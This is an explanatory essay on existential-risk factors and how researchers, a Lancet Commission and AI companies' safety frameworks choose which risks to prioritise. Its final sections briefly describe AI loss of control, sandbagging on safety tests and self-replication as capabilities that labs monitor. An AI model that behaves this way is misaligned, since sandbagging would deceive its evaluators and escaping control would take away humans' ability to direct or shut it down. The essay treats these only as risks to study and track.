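# Risk factors for existential catastrophe and how strategy researchers choose which to prioritise

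## What is a risk factor for existential catastrophe, and what do strategy researchers do?

An existential catastrophe is an event or process, such as human extinction, that permanently destroys humanity's long-term potential. A risk factor is anything that makes such a catastrophe more likely. Researchers' lists of risk factors include misaligned AI (an AI system that pursues goals its makers and users did not intend), engineered pandemics, war between great powers and lasting totalitarian rule. Strategy researchers look for the best ways to reduce the risk of existential catastrophe.

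Beard and Torres, in *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life*, date existential risk studies to roughly the past two decades, although artists and scientists were imagining a natural end of humanity in the late nineteenth century. The field's vocabulary has not settled, so its main terms need careful definition.

### Existential catastrophe and global catastrophe

The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term "existential risk" in 2002. In *The Precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2020) defines existential risks as "risks that threaten the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". Extinction would destroy that potential, as would a worldwide collapse of civilisation from which humanity never recovered, or a dystopia with no way out.

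Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, gives examples of catastrophes that a definition limited to extinction would miss. A nuclear war or pandemic might leave a small population living at subsistence level, with advanced civilisation never returning. A totalitarian regime might use new technology to take permanent control of the world. Extreme climate change might permanently cut the number of people the Earth can support, without bringing extinction any closer.

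How much potential has to go? Ord leaves the threshold vague on purpose, asking only that the greater part be gone and very little remain. Greaves makes the idea more exact with expected value, the average value of the possible futures weighted by their probabilities. On one version that Greaves considers, an event C is an existential catastrophe if

E(V) − E(V given C) > α × [E(V) − E(V given X)]

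Here V is the value of the future, X is the immediate, painless extinction of humanity, and α is a large fraction. Greaves suggests 90%, though 50% would also be reasonable. The event must reduce the value of the future by more than that fraction of the reduction that extinction today would cause.

Greaves illustrates a problem with the formula by imagining a dictatorship that has taken over the world. A resistance hopes to topple it, and only the inner circle knows that powerful AI has made the regime permanent. If everyone else found out, their expectations for the future would fall sharply, so the formula would count the discovery itself as a catastrophe. Greaves would rather treat the takeover as the catastrophe, and so leans towards a version that counts only what an event causes. Risk factors need the same causal reading, so a pessimistic new study that raises everyone's estimate of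 the danger is a risk factor only if it also increases the danger itself.

Using extinction as the standard also assumes a disputed ethical view. Greaves points out that early extinction is not clearly an enormous loss under some theories of population ethics, and that some people would welcome it because of what humans do to other species. Greaves thinks even these people would probably agree that a permanent totalitarian takeover would be an existential catastrophe.

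A global catastrophe is a worldwide disaster from which humanity may still recover. The Spanish flu was a global catastrophe that civilisation survived. It killed 3–6% of the world's population, according to *#72*, an 80,000 Hours podcast episode with Ord as its guest (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris, 2020). Ord does not count even "new dark ages", terrible as they would be, as an existential catastrophe if humanity could recover from them.

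Some existential catastrophes might not look like disasters. *Venn diagrams of existential, global, and suffering catastrophes* includes a possible slide into totalitarian rule with little bloodshed or economic damage. Convergence Analysis' *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes* adds slow cases, such as a climate that passes a point of no return long before the worst effects arrive. Ord compares this to parents who choose not to educate their child, which causes no immediate suffering but may be a lifelong loss.

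The word "risk" has several meanings. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) distinguishes at least four, including an unwanted event and its cause. Convergence Analysis found a paper on pandemics that gives each one a one in ten thousand chance of "causing an existential risk". Read literally, this makes no sense, because any global pandemic carries at least some risk of extinction. The intended word was presumably "catastrophe". A 2025 journal review, *Extinction of the human species*, uses "existential risk" and "extinction risk" interchangeably for its own purposes. Here "existential risk" means the probability of an existential catastrophe in any of its three forms, or a particular source of that probability.

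### Direct risks, risk factors and security factors

Health researchers can count how much ill health is due to each disease, such as cancer or heart attacks. They can also ask how much ill health would disappear if nobody smoked. Smoking is a risk factor rather than a disease. It makes several diseases more likely, so the ill health it causes is already included in the counts for those diseases. Ord worked on global health before turning to existential risk, and borrowed the idea of a risk factor from there.

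An asteroid or a supervolcano is like a disease in this comparison, because it could itself destroy humanity's potential. Ord calls such things existential risks, though "direct risks" is a clearer name. War between great powers is more like smoking. Tse (2018), in *Risks from Great Power Conflicts*, had already compared it to tobacco and described how it might cause harm indirectly. War speeds up technological development, and countries accept more danger in order to get a technology first. Tse's example is India, which began developing nuclear weapons after its 1962 war with China. If countries raced for advanced AI in the same way, they might cut back on safety research, and the AI could then cause a catastrophe even without any fighting.

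The size of a risk factor is roughly how much total existential risk would fall if the factor went away. This measure allows war and asteroids to be compared on one scale, which was much of Ord's purpose. He had noticed that effective altruists, who try to use evidence and reason to do as much good as possible, tended to treat people who worked on asteroids as colleagues and people who worked on relations between China and America as outsiders, even though the risk from asteroids is very low.

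The reference entry *Existential risk factor* defines a security factor as one that decreases the probability of an existential catastrophe. Ord suggests that better education might be one. "Existential security" is different. It is a condition in which, as *What is existential security* puts it in Ord's words, existential risk "is low and stays low". Staying low matters because risk accumulates over time. A steady risk of 0.1% a year leaves only about a 37% chance of getting through a thousand years.

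Ord also called the idea "a dangerous observation". Almost anything people already value can seem like a security factor, so someone who cares about existential risk may end up doing popular work where one more person changes little. Arden Koehler, one of the interviewers, worried about motivated reasoning, since people may conclude that what they already wanted to do reduces existential risk.

### Where usage differs

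Not everyone uses the terms as Ord does. In January 2020, Convergence Analysis gave misaligned AI as an example of a "risk factor worth thinking about". Ord treats it as a direct risk because humans could lose control of their future to systems more intelligent than they are, and that loss would itself be the catastrophe. In *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022) are closer to Ord's usage. They apply "risk factor" to present and near-future AI, and distinguish this from the danger of unaligned artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities. Whether AI counts as a risk factor or a direct risk therefore depends on which systems and harms a writer has in mind.

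Some researchers don't separate direct risks from risk factors, because many hazards can be both. An engineered pandemic could kill everyone, or it could set off famine and war that kill the survivors. Misaligned AI might use an engineered disease as a weapon. War is Ord's main example of a risk factor, but it could also cause an existential catastrophe directly. 80,000 Hours' *Great power conflict* puts the chance of that happening in the next century somewhere between 0.05% and 2%.

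Climate change is also both a direct risk and a risk factor. Ord thinks it could conceivably destroy humanity's potential in some way nobody has identified. It also uses up governments' willingness to cooperate and the time of people who might otherwise work on other dangers. His rough guess is that this indirect contribution is about as large as the direct one, or somewhat larger.

*Existential Risk is a single category* takes the objection furthest. It argues that people should ask whether climate change contributes to existential risk instead of whether it is an existential risk. On this view, interventions should be judged by their total effect, regardless of how many steps the effect takes.

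That seems right for adding up what is at stake, but the distinction still helps anyone trying to work out how a harm would come about. A risk factor can be no more serious than the direct risks it increases, so anyone who claims that a social trend endangers humanity should say which catastrophe it makes more likely, and by how much. From here on, "risk factor" means anything that raises the probability of existential catastrophe, and "direct risk" appears where the difference matters.

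### From values to action

Rozendal, Shovelain and Kristoffersson define strategy research as "high-level research on how to best achieve a high-level goal", and place it between research on values and research on tactics. The definition comes from an earlier post in which they also argued for founding Convergence Analysis.

Values research is roughly ethics. Values researchers study what is worth caring about and arrive at a goal, such as minimising existential risk. Strategy researchers take that goal as given and study how best to reach it, including how to divide money among the risks given how large each one is and how soon it may arrive. Tactics researchers study how to carry out one part of the plan. If the plan includes easing competition around human-level AI, they might study how to foster trust between the US and Chinese governments on AI development. Implementation is carrying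 the plan out. The boundaries between these levels are blurry, and findings at one level often lead people to revisit another.

Many of these researchers give great weight to future generations. Ord notes that the Earth will remain habitable for hundreds of millions of years, so a catastrophe now could prevent an immense number of future lives. Beard and Torres link one wave of the field to this emphasis on future generations, known as longtermism. Concern for people alive now can also justify the work, since a catastrophe in the coming decades would kill them or ruin their lives.

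Rozendal and colleagues argue that strategy is worth spending time on before acting, because people who skip this stage still have a strategy, but one they haven't examined. Their example is the assumption that one should try to persuade influential people of anything that seems important. If someone approaches the wrong policymakers, or approaches the right ones clumsily, governments may take the subject less seriously afterwards.

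They also have a model of when strategy research is worthwhile. Progress at each level of research follows an S-curve. It is slow at first, because the goal is unclear and nobody has sorted out the questions. It speeds up as answers show which questions to ask next, then slows again once researchers have solved the big problems or given up on them. Rozendal and colleagues judged that the field had a fairly clear goal but no clear strategy, and concluded that extra effort should go into strategy.

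Rozendal and colleagues offer no data for the curve, so it is a plausible picture more than a finding. They concede that strategy research takes time to produce benefits, and that the case for acting on the current best guess gets stronger the nearer we are to something like human-level AI. The research can also do harm, for instance by giving a malicious reader an idea. A commenter named Max raised a different doubt, that many crucial considerations may remain but this kind of research has nearly exhausted the ones it can reliably find. Rozendal and colleagues can point to past successes, such as the realisation that AI and synthetic biology might be existential risks, but these don't settle whether the research can still reliably find more.

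### The four parts of strategy research

Convergence Analysis divides strategy research into mapping the space, constructing strategies, modelling causality and prioritising between strategies. Its post includes a small example from biosecurity, the effort to prevent dangerous outbreaks of disease, that can easily be extended to all four.

Researchers first map the interventions, consequences and risk factors worth considering. They do this first because they cannot weigh an option they have not thought of. For biosecurity, the interventions might include funding PhDs, recruiting senior researchers from other fields, and introducing experts to policymakers. Convergence Analysis suggests looking at what others already do, then at what lies between the known options, beyond them, or in a different direction. For example, lending a senior scientist to a health ministry would fall between recruiting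 researchers and introducing experts to policymakers. The list should also include ways an intervention could backfire, such as by giving overdramatic warnings that make officials less willing to listen next time.

Strategy researchers then combine the options, since the order matters and some help each other. Senior researchers can supervise PhD students, so it may make sense to recruit the senior researchers first. Introductions to policymakers may go badly if too few experts yet have good advice to give. One possible strategy is to recruit and train people first and approach governments later. Another is to approach governments right away with the few experts who already exist, on the grounds that governments are slow.

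Modelling causality means tracing how each strategy would lead to the outcome that matters. For example, funding PhDs lowers the risk of a catastrophic pandemic only if the graduates stay in the field, learn something useful, and get officials to act on it in time. Researchers can look at what similar programmes achieved, and they can describe the steps in words or quantify them. Convergence Analysis cites a quantitative model in which ALLFED, a group that studies how to feed people after a global disaster, estimates what a package of work on alternative foods would achieve.

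To prioritise, researchers compare the finished strategies, either by calculating expected value explicitly or by judging it more roughly. They now compare the biosecurity plan with its own variants and with plans for other dangers, such as nuclear war. Convergence Analysis expects the best strategies to be far better than typical ones, as with start-up companies, so choosing well would be worth a lot of effort. One common method is to score problems by their importance, tractability and neglectedness. Researchers also consider which risks should get money first, which may not be the ones that should get the most in the long run.

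One reader commented under the post that they guessed modelling causality would be the hard part. A contributor to the post was inclined to agree, but suspected that mapping is harder than it looks, because it is easy to map part of the space and mistake it for most of it. For example, people who studied nuclear war long overlooked what may be its most dangerous effect, nuclear winter, in which the climatic effects of the war cause mass starvation. Ord told Wiblin and colleagues that nobody thought of nuclear winter until 1982 and 1983, although people had argued since 1945 about whether the bomb could end the world. Research on the atmospheres of other planets helped to prompt the idea.

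## Which candidates have researchers listed?

In *The Precipice*, Ord groups the direct risks by where they come from. The natural risks are asteroids and comets, supervolcanic eruptions and exploding stars. People have already created the risks of nuclear war, climate change and other environmental damage. The future risks come mostly from technologies still in development: engineered pandemics, misaligned AI, inescapable dystopias, and a few more speculative dangers such as nanotechnology, which would build materials and machines atom by atom. Ord discusses natural pandemics together with engineered ones, partly because farming and air travel have changed how diseases start and spread. He also includes risks nobody has foreseen.

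Ord thinks natural risks add very little to total existential risk, because humanity has survived them for some 200,000 years. This argument doesn't apply to technologies that are only a few decades old or don't exist yet.

Ord's list of risk factors is shorter and looser. It includes great-power war, global economic stagnation, environmental collapse and a breakdown of the international order. He suggests looking for things that would put humanity under stress or make it worse at making decisions. Many things fit that description, so his list is far from complete.

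### Questions that divide longtermists

Michael Aird covered risk factors more fully in *Crucial questions for longtermists*, which he compiled for Convergence Analysis in 2020. It lists questions whose answers might change how longtermists spend their money and time. Many concern particular dangers, so it also works as a list of candidates.

Aird listed AI, biotechnology, nanotechnology and the ways these might combine under emerging technologies. He listed nuclear weapons, climate change, and totalitarianism and other dystopias under specific existential risks. His last group, for non-specific risks, risk factors and security factors, includes global catastrophes and the collapse of civilisation, war, and the quality of institutions and decision-making.

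Aird uses sub-questions to break candidates into parts. For totalitarianism, he separates the chance that a global regime arises from the chance that it lasts long enough to be an existential catastrophe. He also asks whether moves towards world government would raise this risk while lowering others. For climate change, he asks separately about the direct risk, the risks of geoengineering (deliberate changes to the climate), and how much warming increases other existential risks.

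Aird distinguishes five possible outcomes of a collapse: extinction, permanent stagnation, repeated collapse, full recovery, and a "scarred" recovery, in which the economy and technology return but humanity's long-term prospects stay worse. One sub-question is how small a population could be and still have enough genetic diversity to survive. A reader with a background in population biology replied that genetics was probably not the most important factor in whether humanity would recover.

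Aird's main list leaves out asteroids and supervolcanoes because he wanted questions that longtermists disagree on, or that some of them have not noticed, and whose answers could change their strategies. He put questions about natural risks other than pandemics in a side collection, along with others that seemed less important or did not clearly divide people. The main list therefore omits some dangers that nobody disputes.

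### The Lancet Commission

In October 2026 a group from public health published a very different list in the medical journal *The Lancet*. The Lancet Commission on 21st Century Global Threats to Health had two chairs. Natalia Kanem was head of the UN Population Fund when the work began, and Christopher Murray directs the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME) at the University of Washington. They announced the commission in December 2022 with the journal's editor, Richard Horton, according to Anderson (2026), in *Is The World Ending?*

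Down To Earth's *Lancet Commission will look at factors that will impact population health* describes the commission's members as current and former heads of state, leaders of intergovernmental organisations and public health institutions, health funders, and people from civil society and youth organisations. Marshak's *Ученые назвали 17 угроз здоровью человечества в этом столетии* puts their number at 37. Judging by those categories, most members had run or funded health systems, and few had researched existential risk.

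The commission's list changed during its work. In IHME's *Tackling the global health threats of the future* (2022), Murray gave pandemics, climate change, conflict, ageing populations, high body mass index and antimicrobial resistance as examples of what the commission would examine. Down To Earth adds food insecurity, the erosion of women's reproductive rights and "fraying multilateralism". Neither account mentions AI. CSIS's *Dr. Chris Murray, IHME*, an interview from shortly before the commission published its work, describes malicious use of AI as a "wildcard" that the commission had to take into account.

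The Lancet commissioners narrowed hundreds of possible threats to 17, according to Europa Press' *Las 17 amenazas catastróficas que decidirán la salud humana antes de 2100* (2026). They drew on historical evidence and a new IHME analysis of risks in 204 countries and territories. Each threat on the list had to be among "the largest causes of future health loss that are amenable to policy action", according to World Health Summit's *Launch of the Findings from the Lancet Commission*.

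The commissioners compared the threats using disability-adjusted life-years, or DALYs. One DALY is a year of healthy life lost to illness, disability or early death. For each threat, they modelled plausible best and worst scenarios for 2025 to 2100. The difference between the two is the loss that good policy could avoid.

They then arranged the threats in a pyramid. At the top are two that could cause human extinction by 2100, nuclear war and malicious use of AI. Below these are 15 "major catastrophic threats", and at the bottom is the wider range of risks to health. Dockrill (2026), in *Experts Identified The Gravest Health Threats Facing Humanity*, names the 15:

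- air pollution, climate change, natural pandemics and antimicrobial resistance
- childhood malnutrition, obesity, high blood pressure, smoking and high alcohol use
- poor mental health and unhealthy ageing
- conventional armed conflict, income inequality, low educational attainment and the collapse of international aid for health

Each of these passes a threshold of one billion DALYs by 2100, about the harm done by two COVID-19 pandemics. Accounts differ on which loss has to pass the threshold. Kanem, whom Anderson quotes, described it as the total loss forecast if things go on as expected, while Dockrill describes it as the avoidable loss. The two figures could differ a lot for a threat that does great harm but is hard to reduce.

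The ranking by avoidable losses differs from the order of the pyramid. Obesity comes first with 23.1 billion DALYs, followed by low educational attainment with 16.1 billion and income inequality with 13.8 billion. Malicious AI accounts for 10.4 billion and nuclear conflict for 9.35 billion. Limiting warming to about 1.8 °C instead of 4.4 °C would avoid 1.89 billion, but Europa Press notes that this covers only direct harms that researchers can measure today, such as extreme heat and air pollution. It leaves out drought, displacement and effects on mental health. Adding the figures together would count some losses more than once, because one person can suffer from several of these problems at the same time.

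The figures for AI and nuclear war are averages over vastly different possible futures. The commissioners estimated that preventing nuclear conflict would avoid about 133 million deaths by 2100, taking into account how likely such a conflict is. *Human extinction ‘now possible’ doctors warn* (Cribb, 2026) reports a range from no deaths to extinction, defined here as fewer than 5,000 people left alive.

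### Why only two threats have "extinction potential"

The commissioners had no historical record of human extinction to model, so they relied on expert opinion and on superforecasters, people who have predicted world events unusually well. Anderson traces the commission's figures to a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022 with 89 superforecasters and 80 subject experts. The superforecasters estimated a 0.4% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the AI specialists estimated 3%. These forecasts were four years old when the commission published them, and AI had changed a great deal since.

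Besides the forecasts, the commissioners considered how nuclear war could lead to extinction through a nuclear winter, which would cause famine even in countries far from the fighting. They also counted 22 accidents with nuclear weapons and 21 close calls between 1948 and 2010, which Cribb cites as evidence that the danger is real.

The commissioners kept other candidates out of the top group because they considered only the period up to 2100. They accepted that an asteroid or a supervolcano could in theory cause extinction, but judged both too unlikely this century. According to Cribb, they thought climate change might threaten extinction only in later centuries. They left out "mirror life", organisms built from mirror-image versions of the molecules in ordinary living things, because nobody has made it and they thought it too early to quantify the danger. The top two threats are therefore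 the ones that could cause extinction before 2100 and for which there was a forecast to cite. According to Cribb, the commissioners called their own conclusion about these two threats "tenuous".

The name "malicious AI" is also misleading. The category covers people who use AI to design diseases or wreck financial systems, but the passages Cribb quotes include "loss of control through the emergence of agentic, unaligned artificial general intelligence". That is misaligned AI, which needs different remedies. Checking who may use a powerful model helps against terrorists, but does little if the model's own goals are the problem.

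None of the 15 entries covers diseases engineered without AI, although Ord considers engineered pandemics one of the largest risks. Diseases designed with AI belong under malicious AI, and natural pandemics have their own entry.

### What the Lancet list was for

Kanem said obesity and low educational attainment appeared beside nuclear war because the definition of a threat was "deliberately inclusive". The commissioners were writing for governments and funders who have to divide money among many health problems. In 2022 they promised "roadmaps" to help turn their findings into investment priorities. Murray wanted to find strategies that worked against many threats at once. Ibrahim Abubakar, a commissioner from University College London, said the aim was to help policymakers understand the risks and how to reduce them, according to *Nuclear conflict, malicious AI use could threaten humanity’s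 survival by 2100* (2026).

The recommendations fit that purpose. The commissioners want governments to build health systems ready for these threats, invest much more in breakthrough innovation, and set up a body to monitor the threats continually. A strong health system would help with both obesity and a new pandemic, so it makes sense to consider the two together.

The ranking by DALYs is a poor guide to existential risk, though. Avoidable harm from obesity is more than twice that from malicious AI, yet obesity could hardly destroy humanity's long-term potential. The ranking also leaves out harm after 2100, so extinction in 2090 would count as the loss of ten years of human health, whereas Ord would say nearly all of the loss lies in the centuries afterwards.

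Some candidates appear on more than one list for different reasons. Ord was interested in education as a possible security factor, whereas the commissioners included low educational attainment because schooling improves health and lowers death rates among the children of educated mothers.

| Candidate | Ord | Convergence Analysis | Lancet Commission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asteroids and supervolcanoes | Natural risk | Side collection | Too unlikely by 2100 |
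| Nuclear war | Present-day risk | Specific risk | Extinction potential |
| Climate change | Present-day risk and risk factor | Specific risk | Major threat |
| Natural pandemics | Future risk, with engineered ones | Under biotechnology | Major threat |
| Engineered pandemics | Future risk | Under biotechnology | Only if made with AI |
| Misaligned AI | Future risk | Under AI | Within "malicious AI" |
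| Nanotechnology | Future risk | Emerging technology | Absent |
| Lasting totalitarian rule | Future risk | Specific risk | Absent |
| War between great powers | Risk factor | Non-specific | Major threat, as conventional conflict |
| Weak institutions | Risk factor, as breakdown of international order | Non-specific | Absent |
| Antimicrobial resistance | Absent | Under biotechnology | Major threat |
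| Low education | Better education as a security factor | Absent | Major threat |
| Obesity | Absent | Absent | Major threat |

Nuclear war, climate change, pandemics and AI are on all three lists. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the Lancet commissioners took their extinction forecasts from a tournament about existential risk and so were partly repeating the field's concerns. Totalitarian rule is absent from the Lancet list because a regime that took power without much bloodshed might cause little loss of healthy life, which is what DALYs measure.

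### Sorting by hazard or by what fails

Ord and the commissioners mostly sort candidates by hazard, the thing that does the damage, such as an asteroid or a virus. This is easy to understand and matches how scientists specialise, but it works less well when hazards combine. A disease that someone designs with AI could go under AI or pandemics, and a careless researcher might count it twice.

Avin and colleagues (2018), in *Classifying global catastrophic risks*, proposed describing each scenario by three features instead. The first is which critical system fails, meaning one that people need to survive. These systems range from the cells and organs of the human body to ecosystems and the social and technical systems that supply food, water and health care. The second is how the harm spreads around the world. It might travel through the air or oceans, through networks people have built, or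 by copying itself, as viruses and computer worms do. The third is why people failed to prevent or limit the harm, with reasons ranging from individual biases to poor coordination between institutions.

In the worst cases, an asteroid impact, a supervolcanic eruption and a nuclear war would all spread dust or smoke through the atmosphere, dimming the sun and ruining harvests. Because the same system fails and the harm spreads in the same way, a method of growing food with little sunlight would help in all three cases. Prevention would still differ, since diplomacy can stop a war but not an eruption. Researchers who sort only by hazard might assign the three cases to separate groups of specialists and miss the common remedy.

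The method also works better for the AI-designed disease. Researchers can record that human bodies fail, that the disease spreads by copying itself, and that prevention might fail because a company released a model without adequate safeguards. They don't have to decide whether the scenario is "really" about AI.

Lasting totalitarian rule fits less well into Avin and colleagues' classification. They were classifying global catastrophes, and their approach suits mass death better than a bad state of the world that persists. Under a stable dictatorship, food supplies and health care might keep working for centuries while humanity still lost its potential. Other researchers classify risks by vulnerability and exposure, which also directs attention away from the hazard itself.

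### Which candidates get the most study

A candidate can be listed without being studied much. *The state of global catastrophic risk research* (Jehn et al., 2025) covers all 3,437 documents in OpenAlex, a large database of scholarly work, that mention global catastrophic risk or existential risk. It sorts them into ten clusters by grouping documents that cite many of the same works. Some clusters match familiar candidates, including advanced AI, climate change and pandemics, while others deal with the field's concepts. The literature also extends into economics, agriculture, psychology and philosophy.

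They found about 150 new documents a year, a tiny number compared with the whole literature on climate change or infectious disease. Their method leaves out papers that use neither phrase, even though a paper on asteroid orbits or the spread of influenza may be very useful for reducing existential risk. The clusters therefore show what people study when they think of themselves as studying global catastrophe, not everything that is known about each danger.

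Jehn and colleagues also found that most of the research comes from the United States and the United Kingdom and that a small group of people wrote many of the articles. If the same few people write the papers and compile the lists, a danger they all overlook can stay off every list for a long time.

### How researchers look for new candidates

Convergence Analysis suggests looking for new interventions between, beyond and at right angles to the known ones. The same prompts also work for risks. For instance, the use of AI in systems that warn of nuclear attack lies between AI and nuclear war. Mirror life goes beyond the engineered microbes that people already worry about. Nuclear winter was at right angles to the blast and radiation that people had been studying.

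These prompts can produce far more ideas than anyone has time to study, so researchers still need some test for deciding which candidates to include. The prompts also depend on ideas researchers already have, since it is hard to start from one that nobody has thought of.

Convergence Analysis also asks how often people have discovered new risks in the past, and whether the rate is changing. A falling rate would suggest that the lists are nearly complete, unless people have stopped looking. A steady rate would strengthen the case for keeping some money and staff free for risks that nobody has identified yet. *Crucial questions* leaves open both the rate of discovery and the value of horizon scanning.

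Horizon scanning is an organised search for early signs of new threats and opportunities. In a common version, each expert proposes several issues and scores everyone's proposals in private. The group then discusses the leading ones and scores them again. *Bioengineering horizon scan 2020* (Kemp and colleagues, 2020) had 38 participants and listed 20 issues, including malicious uses of chemicals that affect the brain and the use in farming of gene drives, which spread a chosen gene through a wild population.

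Private scoring makes it harder for one confident person to sway the group. But it cannot produce an idea that no participant has had, so the choice of participants matters a great deal, especially in a field where a few people do much of the writing. It is also hard to tell whether a scan worked, because an issue that never causes harm might have been a false alarm, or people might have acted on the warning in time.

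The Lancet commissioners want a standing monitor, which CSIS describes as a rolling annual review. It could add mirror life once researchers can estimate the danger. The commissioners also held back on plastics, pesticides and heavy metals because the evidence did not yet support reliable forecasts. Waiting makes sense for pollutants that people already encounter every day, because the data will come. But the best time to act on mirror life is probably before anyone has made it, when there may be almost nothing to measure.

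## What earns a candidate a place on the map?

Researchers rarely explain how they decided what to list. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, reviewed overviews of AI risk and judged their coverage and categories "fairly subjective". Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) complain that assessments of AI systems often rest on "undocumented assumptions about risk priorities". Still, the arguments people make about particular candidates suggest five tests:

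- Someone can describe, step by step, how the candidate could lead to an existential catastrophe.
- Researchers know whether it raises or lowers the risk.
- Its effect is large enough to matter.
- It is distinct enough from the other entries that nobody counts the same danger twice.
- Knowing about it could change what someone decides to do.

Nobody has published these tests as a set. Chin argues explicitly for describing the path, and Aird chose questions for his list partly by whether the answers could change longtermists' strategies. The tests of direction, size and distinctness are reconstructed from disputes over particular cases, though AI companies have written down their own versions of the size test.

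A candidate can pass some tests and fail others. It is easy to describe how a large asteroid could cause extinction, but by Ord's estimate asteroids add very little to total risk. His catalogue of dangers still includes them, while Aird's main list of open questions leaves them out, so the right tests depend on what a list is for.

### Describing the path

Chin finds that most warnings about human extinction from AI are vague and give few concrete steps from today's systems to a catastrophe. Chin therefore models six risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; sudden loss of control; gradual loss of control; environmental damage; and geopolitical conflict. Each model has a hazard, an event and a consequence. For weapons, the hazard is an AI model that can help make them, the event is the release of a weapon, and the consequence is mass injury and death. Chin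 then adds the other conditions that must hold for the hazard to lead to the consequence. These conditions show where someone could intervene, for example by checking who uses the AI model or by making it harder to steal.

Writing out the steps also reveals any that are missing. Chin counts several million deaths as a catastrophe, so a path to catastrophe in Chin's sense can end there. A path to existential catastrophe has to go further. For a pandemic, the researcher has to explain why no group of survivors would ever rebuild.

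A detailed path can be misleading, though. If each of five steps has a 50% chance once the earlier ones have happened, the whole sequence has about a 3% chance, even though the detail may make it sound more convincing. But several unlikely paths can lead to the same catastrophe, so finding a weak step in one doesn't show that the candidate is harmless.

### When the direction is unclear

Ord lists global economic stagnation as a risk factor because it could put stress on humanity. Aird thinks this is probably right, but adds that some kinds of stagnation could lower existential risk. For example, if research slowed along with the economy, dangerous technologies would arrive later and people would have more time to prepare.

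The effect of raising growth may also depend on its starting level. Aird suggests that raising growth from a very low level could protect humanity, while raising it from a high level could add to the danger. Ord discusses variables that raise risk over part of their range and lower it over another, but he doesn't apply the idea to growth. Aird called his objection a nitpick, and he and Ord don't seem to disagree much.

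The direction can also depend on the period someone has in mind. Aird mentions an economics paper that, on a quick reading, seemed to find that growth lowers total existential risk but might raise the annual risk in the short run. Some invented numbers show how both could be true. Suppose humanity has to get through a dangerous period before better technology and institutions make it safe. With fast growth, the period lasts 50 years and the risk is 0.3% a year. With slow growth, it lasts 200 years and the risk is 0.1% a year. The total risks are:

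Fast growth: 1 − 0.997^50 ≈ 14%

Slow growth: 1 − 0.999^200 ≈ 18%

Slow growth cuts the annual risk by two-thirds but still raises the total risk. If the slow period lasted only 100 years, the total risk would be about 10%, and slow growth would be safer. So whether stagnation is a risk factor depends partly on how long it would prolong the danger, which nobody knows.

A stronger world government is hard to classify for a different reason, because it could make one catastrophe less likely and another more likely. It might prevent wars between great powers by settling their disputes and enforcing the results. But it would give a would-be dictator a single set of institutions to capture, and afterwards there might be no rival state to oppose the regime or take in refugees. Convergence Analysis raises the same problem with surveillance technology. Better surveillance might catch someone building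 a biological weapon, but it might also help a dictatorship last forever.

Splitting a candidate like world government into parts often helps. An international body that inspects biological laboratories would probably be of little use to a dictator, but a world police force would be very useful. Researchers may be able to agree on whether each of these raises or lowers risk, even if they can't agree about world government as a whole.

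Not knowing whether a factor raises or lowers existential risk is a poor reason to leave it off the map. If the effect could be large either way, finding out which may be more useful than studying a factor that everyone agrees has a small effect.

### The written rules of AI companies

AI companies have some of the most explicit rules for inclusion. Twelve of them have published safety frameworks, which describe how they intend to manage catastrophic risks from their most advanced models (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2026, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*). The rules have some legal weight because California requires large developers to publish frameworks and can fine them up to $1 million for each violation.

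Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, which the company announced in April 2026 in *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI*, covers risks that meet all four of these conditions:

- Plausible: Meta can identify a causal path to the outcome, and at least one scenario along that path that it can simulate.
- Catastrophic: the harm would be large, devastating and potentially irreversible.
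- Net new: nobody could already bring about the outcome at the same scale, by the same kind of person or at the same cost, without general-purpose AI.
- "Instantaneous or irremediable": people would feel the catastrophic effects immediately, or nobody would have a feasible way to prevent or repair them once the outcome had occurred.

The "net new" condition is the least obvious. It concerns what AI adds to a danger, so even an enormous danger can fail it. Suppose a well-funded state laboratory can already make a certain pathogen. An AI model that helped the same laboratory make it at the same cost would add nothing new, but a model that let a few people with little training make it would meet the condition.

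OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has very similar conditions, based partly on an earlier version of Meta's. It also requires a risk to be measurable, meaning that capability tests can closely track the potential for harm. Its threshold for severity is thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage, which is far below an existential catastrophe. In May, OpenAI (2026) described the framework as still the foundation of its approach. The criteria in the *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, also include a credible path to extreme harm and effects that could be instantaneous or irreversible.

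These rules suit companies deciding whether to release a model, because they need dangers they can test for and results they can act on. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who follows AI closely, objects in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that the framework covers only specific, named and measurable dangers. A danger that is hard to measure could still be severe.

Stelling and colleagues scored the twelve frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Nine companies monitored only two to four kinds of risk, and most didn't explain their choice. OpenAI and Meta stood out for stating conditions for inclusion, but neither explained why the risks it had left out failed them. Cohere said it excluded self-replicating AI and some other dangers because it considered the research on them immature, a reason that could apply to almost any new risk.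 Stelling and colleagues also found that no company had committed to a process for finding entirely new kinds of risk, and all twelve scored between 0 and 10% on this criterion.

They were assessing an earlier version of Meta's framework. The current one describes workshops where experts look for new catastrophic outcomes, and it includes loss of control, in which humans lose the ability to direct or shut down AI systems and cannot feasibly regain it. For this outcome, Meta relaxes its demand for a complete path and tracks risk factors, in Ord's sense. It watches for the failure of two safeguards, the ability to understand a model before release and the ability to monitor it in use. It assumes that losing control would eventually lead to catastrophic harm, and doesn't try to list the catastrophes that might follow.

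OpenAI has a second list for capabilities that don't yet meet all its conditions. The list includes "sandbagging", in which a model performs differently in safety tests than in real use, and a model's ability to survive and copy itself without human help. OpenAI studies these capabilities further and may move them to the main list.

### Disruptions that accumulate

Meta notes that some catastrophic harms may not meet its conditions because they unfold gradually or people could partly repair them, and it leaves these to other safety processes. Existential risk researchers have no other processes to rely on, so they have to decide whether slow dangers belong on the map.

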